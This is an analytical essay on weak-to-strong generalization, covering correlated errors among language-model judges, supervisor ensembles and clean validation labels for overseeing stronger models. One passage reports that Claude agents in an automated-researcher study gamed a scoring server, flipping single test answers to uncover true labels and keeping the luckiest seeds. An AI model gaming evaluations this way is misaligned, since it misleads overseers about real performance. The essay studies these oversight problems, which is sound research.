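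Language models fail this condition badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. To measure how much independent information the panel contained, Kohli used

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

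where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the total above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the panel's nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges chose the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when given the correct answers.

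Human annotators looked more independent than the models on Kohli's three language datasets, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes compared with 2.2 to 2.5. But the human majority also defined the correct answer, so any mistake that most annotators made counted as correct. The comparison therefore can't show whether people share blind spots, which is the main concern when people supervise AI.

Other studies find the same pattern among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly known relationship gave the same answer on over 99 percent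 of the questions both got wrong. It also finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. If this continues, replacing weak supervisors with better ones will make each supervisor more accurate, but agreement between them will be weaker evidence that a label is correct.

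### Ensembles of weak supervisors

Some weak-to-strong experiments do use several supervisors. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) used up to five small models from different families as supervisors, each with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether an answer to a science question is correct. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from 68.5 to 73.1 percent, and the student, Qwen-7B, scored 89.8 percent when trained on true labels.

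Cui and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels. The simplest trains the student on every supervisor's label and averages the losses. The second uses FlyingSquid to combine the labels, treating each small model as a labeling function. The third, their own Bayesian method, is meant to treat the supervisors as a small sample from a wider range of opinions. The student predicts two positive numbers for each question, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Their ratio gives a probability, and their sum shows how certain the student is. For example, 8 and 2 imply an 80 percent probability, as do 80 and 20, but the larger pair means more certainty.

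| Method, five supervisors | Plain training | With the confidence loss | PGR with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged losses | 83.2% | 85.3% | 0.75 |
| FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% | 0.83 |
| Best student of a single supervisor | 83.2% | 84.3% | 0.68 |

With plain training, the ensemble did no better than the best single supervisor, and the method of combining labels made no difference. The ensemble had an advantage only with the confidence loss, the term from Burns and colleagues that reinforces the student's own predictions. The Bayesian method then beat the best single supervisor's student by 2.3 points. The ensemble's PGR is less informative, because Cui and colleagues averaged it over the individual supervisors. It would likely be lower if measured against the supervisors' combined vote, which was probably more accurate than most of them.

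The supervisors agreed with each other on about 75 percent of test questions. If models with these accuracies made independent mistakes, and were equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, they would agree on only about 59 percent. Cui and colleagues nevertheless describe the observed agreement as low consistency and conclude that the models complement each other. The agreement above 59 percent would inflate the triplet method's accuracy estimates. Agreement of 75 percent gives E = 0.5 for each pair, so a = √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which corresponds to supervisors that are right 85 percent of the time, but they were actually right about 71 percent of the time. Using five different model families evidently did not make agreement a reliable guide to accuracy.

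### Several sources from one model

Developers with only one supervisor can ask it several different questions. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) turned the hand-written rules from the WRENCH benchmark into prompts for a language model. For spam comments on YouTube, one prompt was "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" A yes counted as a vote for spam and a no as an abstention, since many harmless comments ask for nothing. They combined the votes with FlyingSquid and trained a RoBERTa end model on the result.

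The table shows the end model's scores when the labels came from T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters. The last column is for the original rules, combined by majority vote.

| Task | One direct question | Several prompts | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Married couples (F1) | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

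Asking T0++ several questions helped it a great deal. Having separate votes may not explain the whole gain, because the prompts also contained task knowledge from the people who wrote the rules.

Using several prompts worked much less well with smaller GPT-3 models. With Curie, switching from one question to several lowered the F1 for identifying married couples from 49.6 to 41.0. Smith and colleagues also counted how often two prompts gave the same wrong label. T0++ made fewer of these shared errors, while the GPT-3 model Babbage gave strongly correlated answers to different prompts. For some prompts, the smaller models gave the same answer on every example. Several prompts can therefore turn one supervisor into several useful sources, but only if the model responds to the content of each prompt.

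A model can also write the rules as code, which people can then read. In *ScriptoriumWS*, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex wrote rules that covered every message in a text-message spam dataset, while the hand-written rules covered 40.5 percent. When the researchers used generated rules only to fill the gaps left by hand-written ones, the end model's results were mixed. With the simplest prompt, its average F1 for married couples rose from 0.203 to 0.243, but its accuracy on news topics fell from 82.4 to 80.4 percent.

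Separate programs by the same author may not be independent sources. Two of the published examples for YouTube spam search for the word "subscribe", so they will make some of the same mistakes. A reader can see this overlap in the code, but a shared assumption behind two of a model's answers may leave no visible sign.

### What the student inherits

Another experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that accuracy can be a misleading guide to how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The task was to extract details such as restaurant names from requests to a home assistant. TinyLlama was the second-best of the five supervisors, with a score of 67.6, but with the confidence loss its student scored only 65.8, the lowest of any student. BLOOM was the worst supervisor, at 65.1, and its student scored 68.4. The evidence is weak, since each result is an average of three runs that varied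 by around two points.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain how this could happen. Their theory covers students that are linear models on a fixed representation and that minimize squared error. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, so

student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error,

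where A is the error the student would have after training on true labels. Suppose A is 0.02. One supervisor has an error of 0.20, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of 0.40, of which the student can represent only 0.05. The first supervisor's student has an error of 0.22 and the second's has 0.07, so the less accurate supervisor is the better teacher.

Unlabeled data can't show which supervisor that is. If the true values all shifted by some amount, and every supervisor's error shifted to offset it, the labels would stay the same. Comparing supervisors therefore shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share.

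Li and Cai give a small example in which this changes the right decision. Each case has three features, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 at random, and the student can use only u and z. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v. The true value is either u/2 + v or −(u/2 + v).

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
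| Its student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weight for supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical in both cases, but the student is worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other. Even with unlimited unlabeled data, developers could not tell whether training the student was worthwhile. The triplet method avoids this problem only by assuming that the sources share no errors.

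In this theory, a few correct labels can be enough to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors, the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student's representation, and the expected loss from a poor choice shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of correct labels. With at least three supervisors and a suitable independence assumption, only one unknown number remains. But each supervisor's error must be independent of the predictions of students trained on the other supervisors, which independence among the supervisors' errors does not guarantee. Even then, whether the student will outperform the supervisors can't be determined from the supervisors' labels alone.

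The theory doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, and Li and Cai tested it only on artificial data. In one artificial ensemble, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. How often real supervisors resemble the second case is still unknown.

### When a majority vote is enough

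Losing the ability to estimate each source's accuracy may reduce the student's performance very little, since most label models barely improve on a majority vote once the end model is trained. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concludes from this that combining the votes is not the important part of weak supervision.

Several of the results above fit this. In the ensemble of five small models with plain training, FlyingSquid did no better than averaging the losses. Smith and colleagues combined the hand-written rules by majority vote because it gave the best RoBERTa student on all three tasks. Even before a student is trained, a more complex label model has only a small advantage. Zhang and colleagues report an average score across 14 datasets in the WRENCH benchmark of 56.9 for majority vote and between 53.4 and 58.4 for the other label models.

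The three independent sources from the triplet example help to explain why. If both classes are equally common, the best possible combination of their votes always gives the same label as a majority vote:

| Votes | Share of examples | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 99% |
| The 70 percent source dissents | 23% | 94% |
| The 80 percent source dissents | 15% | 84% |
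| The 90 percent source dissents | 11% | 51% |

Knowing the sources' accuracies changes how far to trust the labels here, though it doesn't change any of the labels. Counting votes makes the last three rows look the same, with two votes against one, but the majority is almost certainly right in one of them and has close to an even chance of being right in another.

The label model matters a lot in some exceptions. *Fast and Three-rious* reports that FlyingSquid's end models beat those trained on majority votes by about 30 points of F1 or more on three tasks, and by 0.5 to 4 points on the other four. In the three tasks with large gains, only 3 to 12 percent of examples were positive. Some of the difference may be because FlyingSquid takes the frequency of each class as an input, which a majority vote ignores. Harmful behavior by an AI system would presumably be rare too, so these exceptions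 could be relevant to oversight.

FlyingSquid doesn't always do better when classes are rare, though. In the *ScriptoriumWS* experiments, a simple end model trained on the hand-written rules for text-message spam had an F1 of 0.756 when the rules' labels were combined by majority vote and 0.057 when they were combined by FlyingSquid. Each of the 73 rules labeled 0.7 percent of messages on average, and two rules rarely labeled the same message, so there was very little agreement from which to estimate their accuracy.

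For most tasks, a single supervisor may train a student about as well as several sources would. The bigger problem with using only one is estimating how many labels are wrong. Developers of a film-review classifier can do this by reading a few hundred reviews. When nobody can check the labels, agreement between supervisors might be the only evidence that the labels are right, and mistakes the supervisors share would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

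## Clean labels for choosing and stopping the student

Researchers who train models on labels produced by rules usually have some correct labels too. They hold these out from training as a clean validation set, which they use to compare versions of the model trained with different settings and to decide when to stop training. In the WRENCH benchmark, Zhang and colleagues train end models without true labels, but the datasets come with correctly labeled validation examples, including 500 for question types and 12,000 for news topics. People who supervise a superhuman model may have no validation set, because nobody could correctly label examples of the tasks that matter most.

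### Choosing settings without clean labels

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the results with rules depend on these clean labels. They used eight WRENCH datasets: four for classifying texts, two for identifying how two things in a sentence are related, and two for finding names. On each, they trained RoBERTa-base on the rules' labels with five methods. The simplest was plain fine-tuning. In BOND and COSINE, the model also learns from its own predictions. L2R learns how much weight to give each training example, and MLC learns to correct the labels. Both require validation labels during training.

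The researchers chose the settings, including when to stop training, in three ways: with clean validation labels, with validation labels from the same rules that labeled the training data, and at random. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds. All five methods beat the weak labels on average when the researchers used clean labels, and the more elaborate methods gained the most. With the rules' labels, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with random settings.

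Weak validation labels would work if the rules made random errors. Suppose a rule is wrong on a share a of examples and a student is wrong on a share e, with two classes and independent errors. They agree on a share

(1 − a)(1 − e) + ae.

With a = 0.3, a student with an error of 0.15 agrees with the rule on 64 percent of examples, and one with an error of 0.25 agrees on 60 percent, so the better student scores higher. But a student that has copied the rule, mistakes included, agrees with it on 100 percent and scores highest, even though its error is 0.3. Choosing by weak labels therefore favors the students that have copied the most.

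Very few clean labels are enough to avoid this. Zhu and colleagues found that the methods usually needed only a handful per class to beat the weak labels. The benefit of adding more usually leveled off at about 30 per class, or 200 sentences in name-finding tasks. On film reviews, however, every method but L2R kept improving.

### Training on the clean labels instead

Developers who have clean labels could also train on them. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the full validation sets without using the labeling rules, and it beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case.

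They then compared the two uses of clean labels with fewer labels. COSINE trained on the rules' labels and used the clean ones for validation, while the other models trained directly on the clean ones. COSINE was better with fewer than five clean examples per class. With ten per class, LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small number of parameters, was better on three of the four text classification tasks. On relation tasks, direct training often required 10 to 20 examples per class to do better than COSINE. On the two name-finding datasets, it overtook COSINE with 50 sentences on one and 400 on the other, and those 400 equal only 0.3 percent of the number of weakly labeled sentences. The directly trained models needed no validation set because their settings were fixed in advance and they always trained for 6,000 steps.

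Developers can also do both by training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. This helped in most cases with as few as five clean examples per class. Plain fine-tuning improved the most, and it then matched or beat COSINE and L2R with much less computation. But with 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels added less than 1 percent on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on the clean examples alone.

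The clean examples were most useful where they contradicted the rules. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean labels that agreed with the rules' labels. Performance was best when about half agreed and fell substantially when more than 70 percent did. An example that a rule labeled correctly does little to undo what the student learned from the rule's mistakes.

### The BoxWRENCH reply

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger Than You Think* that these results reflect the datasets more than weak supervision itself. They reproduced the main findings. When classifying questions by type, for example, RoBERTa scored 91.1 percent after training on 50 clean examples per class and 91.0 percent when it had trained on weak labels first. But the old benchmark tasks tend to have only a few classes, all of similar size, require little expertise and come with labeling rules of uneven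 quality. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, includes tasks that have up to 77 classes, have one very common class, or require legal or scientific knowledge.

They measure the value of weak labels by the crossover point. This is the number of clean labels at which a model trained only on those labels catches up with the better of two others: one trained on weak labels alone, and one trained on weak labels and then on the same clean labels. The crossover came before 200 labels on four of six older datasets, but after 1,000 on two new ones, Amazon31 and Banking77. On Claude9, a set of clauses from online terms of service, there was no crossover even with all 200 available clean labels.

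The table shows some of the results, with majority vote as the label model. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for Claude9, where they are F1 averaged over classes.

| Task | Classes | Clean labels | Clean labels only | Weak labels, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (bank customers' questions) | 77 | 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| MASSIVE18 (requests to a voice assistant) | 18 | 254 | 82.0 | 84.5 |
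| MASSIVE18 | 18 | 1,016 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Amazon31 (product categories) | 31 | 1,451 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| Amazon31 | 31 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Claude9 (unfair contract terms) | 9 | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

Better rules also raise the crossover. In ChemProt, the task about chemicals and proteins, one rule that searched for "not" also matched "notable". The researchers fixed such problems and made some rules depend on where the chemical and protein appear in the text. Precision then rose from 0.55 to 0.63, coverage fell from 0.86 to 0.81, and the crossover for F1 moved from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600.

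People can also reuse rules in other languages. Zhang, Cai and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English and applied the existing English rules, which gave crossovers above 1,000 labels. For Norwegian, where they assumed little unlabeled text was available, the crossover was above 1,500. This fits Zhu and colleagues' acknowledgment that their models learned quickly from a few clean examples partly because strong pretrained models exist for English.

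The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Banking77 has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class, close to the ten per class that was often enough in the earlier study. On Amazon31 the two curves cross late, but they are less than a point apart long before then. The evidence for weak labels is strongest on Claude9, and on Banking77 when clean labels are scarce.

The crossover also does not count the clean labels that people used to write the rules. For Amazon31, the researchers consulted 250 labeled examples, in line with earlier work on Banking77. If we count 250 for Banking77 as well, the model that scored 75.2 percent used 500 clean labels in total, and training directly on 500 gives the same score. Developers could recover the advantage by also fine-tuning on those 250 examples, since training on weak labels and then on 500 clean ones gives 82.2 percent.

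### Saving labels and doing without them

BoxWRENCH measures how many clean labels the rules can save, which is useful to a company that wants a cheap classifier. For human supervision of superhuman models, we need to know whether the student still beats its supervisor with no clean labels at all. BoxWRENCH doesn't test this, because even its weakly supervised models use clean validation labels to decide when to stop training.

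The results of Zhu and colleagues are discouraging on this point but not conclusive, because they fine-tuned all of RoBERTa, which has enough capacity to copy keyword rules. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings clearly beat its rule on negative reviews, even though no clean labels were used to choose its settings or stop training. So a student can improve on its rule without clean labels, at least when its representation makes the rule hard to copy.

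Zhu and colleagues also mention that some methods can choose settings without a clean validation set if developers know what share of the training labels is wrong. But without any correct labels, developers would have to estimate that share from the agreement between sources, which works badly when the sources share mistakes.

### True labels in small-model experiments

Weak-to-strong experiments with small models also depend on true labels, though in different places. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, then used the true labels for the first half to train the supervisor and those for the second half to train the ceiling model. In 2025, Lang and colleagues described nearly the same pipeline in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

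Burns and colleagues also used true labels to prepare the data. When more than 55 percent of a dataset belonged to one class, they dropped examples from that class until the two were equal. They relied on this balance to set the cutoff in their confidence loss. They note that on unbalanced data, the share of positive predictions should come from the supervisor instead.

True labels may be most important for choosing among methods. The researchers say they checked students against true labels many times while developing their techniques. They tuned settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. This guards against methods that work only for one model or dataset, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the methods without true labels for similar tasks. Measuring PGR also requires true labels.

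For their main results, however, Burns and colleagues did not use true labels to decide when to stop training. On language tasks, they trained for up to two passes through the data and stopped according to the weak labels on held-out examples. They always trained for five passes on chess and one on reward modeling. Students still beat their supervisors in almost every setting, which is better evidence than most rule experiments offer that students can do so without a clean validation set, although the true labels used for tuning on smaller models probably helped.

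### Stopping on true labels

To find out how much better stopping could help, Burns and colleagues also picked the point in training that scored best on true test labels. They called this "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method. It raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling. On language tasks, the gain was about 15 points over the end of training and 10 points over stopping on weak labels. These figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

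The difference between 15 and 10 suggests that stopping on weak labels gained about 5 points. A small model's labels were therefore somewhat useful for deciding when to stop, whereas the rules' labels in Zhu and colleagues' experiments were no better than random choice. This is probably because a student copies a keyword rule's errors more easily than a small model's, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

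A better training method can reduce the need for true labels. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop added 15 points of PGR with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. On reward modeling, combining stopping on true labels with extra pretraining on the conversations brought PGR to roughly 30 to 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for plain training.

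*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) raises the possibility that larger networks have less need for early stopping. In its experiments, the larger and deeper image networks performed best after fitting all their training labels, including the wrong ones, and early stopping did not visibly help them. But the wrong labels in that study are unpredictable. A weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that a student can learn and apply to new examples, and OpenAI's students got worse before they had seen any example twice, so being able to memorize random errors harmlessly would not have protected them.

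### Searching for methods with a scoreboard

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, went much further in using true labels to choose methods. The researchers asked nine Claude agents to raise PGR for a pair of small models that judged which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agents could not see the true labels directly, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97 after 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000.

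Every score reveals some information about the true labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next. Others changed the answer to a single test question and checked whether PGR went up or down, which revealed the correct label. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was very low, around ten across hundreds of hours.

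Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, even without deliberate cheating. Suppose 100 equally good students have test accuracies that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If the supervisor and the ceiling are ten points apart, this adds 0.25 to the PGR.

Testing on new tasks is a partial remedy. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The researchers allowed further tuning of settings for these tests, so the methods had some help in transferring. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but gives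 its earlier PGR as 0.78 in the technical write-up.

The later paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) separated selection from testing more carefully. It studied how to train models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, and did not involve weak supervision. The agents improved their methods against three to five benchmarks for each behavior and never saw the test examples. The researchers then used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The final test was a separate audit of the model's behavior in simulated conversations, where the methods still reduced the bad behavior. A weak-to-strong study could copy this design, but only for tasks where someone can score the answers at all three stages.

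### A small number of expensive labels

Between thousands of clean labels and none, there is the case in which a team of experts could settle a few hundred hard questions at great expense. Li and Cai calculate how many such labels it would take to determine whether a student is better or worse than its supervisor. In their theory of linear students, the number grows in proportion to

(σ² / γ²) × log(1/δ),

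where σ measures the noise in the clean labels, γ is the size of the student's gain or loss, and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many labels.

Checking several students at once can require more labels. In simulations with an error rate of 10 percent, when the comparisons were all alike, 100 to 110 labels were enough for any number of comparisons from 2 to 256. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed rose with the number of comparisons, from 175 to 749.

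These labels may miss rare cases. If one example in 1,000 involves dangerous behavior of some kind, a random sample of 500 clean labels has a 61 percent chance of containing none. More unlabeled data doesn't help, and a student could look better than its supervisor on the sample while being worse on the dangerous examples.

### Choosing on tasks that people can check

Developers could choose students, or training methods, by how well they do on easier tasks. This requires less of the easier tasks than training on them does, because they would only have to rank the candidates in the same order as the hard tasks would, even if the scores were quite different.

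Choosing a student by its performance on easy problems can fail. In OpenAI's chess experiment, comparing models on easy puzzles would have favored those trained on easy puzzles, although they did no better than untrained models on the hardest ones. Kordi and colleagues found that training on hard questions did not reliably improve performance on easy ones either, and that on one set of science questions, training at one difficulty level produced almost no gain at others. A student that would do well on superhuman work might therefore look unimpressive on work that people can check.

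*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points to a circular problem. If performance on an easier task reliably predicted performance on the hard one, nobody would need to evaluate the hard task. But confirming that the prediction is reliable requires a way to evaluate the hard task.

Another weakness of clean labels from easy tasks is that they would mostly agree with the labels from ordinary human supervisors, who are likely to be right about most of these tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, examples where the two kinds of label agreed were the least useful for correcting a student. Easy-task labels could still help detect a student that has failed completely.

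Researchers can sometimes create examples whose labels they know. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this in astronomy. Its model has to tell real changes in the sky from false detections, but the examples labeled false include some real events. The researchers therefore added artificial examples of real changes and kept the version of the model that rejected the fewest of them. This check doesn't measure how many false detections the model accepts, so a model that accepted everything would pass. Overseers could similarly plant known flaws in a large program and choose the student that finds the most, with a separate check for false alarms. However, planted flaws might be easier to spot than the ones a superhuman system would produce.

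### Consistency tests

Other tests compare a model's answers with each other, so they need no correct labels. Burns and colleagues name consistency as one property of the desired behavior that researchers may be able to measure this way, including basic logical consistency and agreement between answers to many versions of a question.

One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found uses such a test as a training signal. The student sees two chatbot answers, A and B, in both orders. Let p be the probability it gives to A when A comes first, and r the probability it gives to B when B comes first. A consistent student has p = 1 − r, and the method rewards

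(1 − |p − (1 − r)|) × |2p − 1|.

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A student with p = 0.9 and r = 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that always picks whichever answer comes first has p = r = 1 and scores zero.

The full method reached a PGR of 0.93, but the reward does not distinguish a correct judgment from any other stable preference. A student that always picks the longer answer with complete confidence gets a perfect score of 1, and so does one that has perfectly copied a supervisor with the same habit. The method also needed the weak labels because it looks for a direction in the student's activations that separates good answers from bad ones, and uses agreement with those labels to decide which end is "good".

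Another of the agents' methods kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's representation, for instance because similar examples had the same label. This method reached 0.75. It could remove isolated mistakes, but it would miss a systematic error that affects a whole group of similar examples, because their wrong labels would agree with each other.

Both successes also depended on true labels, because the agents found the methods by submitting them for scoring against those labels. Without them, developers would have had little basis for preferring the label-free tests that worked over the many others that sound reasonable, such as the penalty for inconsistent answers to rephrased questions, which did not help OpenAI's students.

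### Proof checkers and open-ended work

A formal proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can give correct labels for problems that no person could solve. Researchers already use these programs to check mathematics found by AI. People don't need to follow the proof, but they must check that the formal statement means what they intended. For this kind of work, the validation labels stay correct however far the student's ability exceeds its supervisors'.

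But a checker that can label a validation set can also label the training set, just as Zhu and colleagues' clean examples could train the model directly. Weak supervision is then mostly unnecessary. Wen and colleagues saw a small version of this on their coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct. Some agents wrote tests and ran the programs, so they needed neither the weak supervisor nor the student.

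The harder cases are those that no program can check. Nobody knows how to state in a formal language that a million lines of code do what the user wanted, or that an assistant is being honest about them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses the suggestion that training on an ever wider set of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to such work. Good results on writing are weak evidence that it will carry over to tasks where human judgment fails, because people can judge writing reliably even though it has no formal test of quality.

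Anthropic hopes to address this gap by finding a weak-to-strong method on tasks with clear scores, then using it to train models to judge vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. The method's results on the scored tasks would take the place of a validation set on the vaguer ones. So far, the agents' best method kept about half of its PGR when it was moved from chat to coding, a drop researchers could measure because both tasks had true labels.
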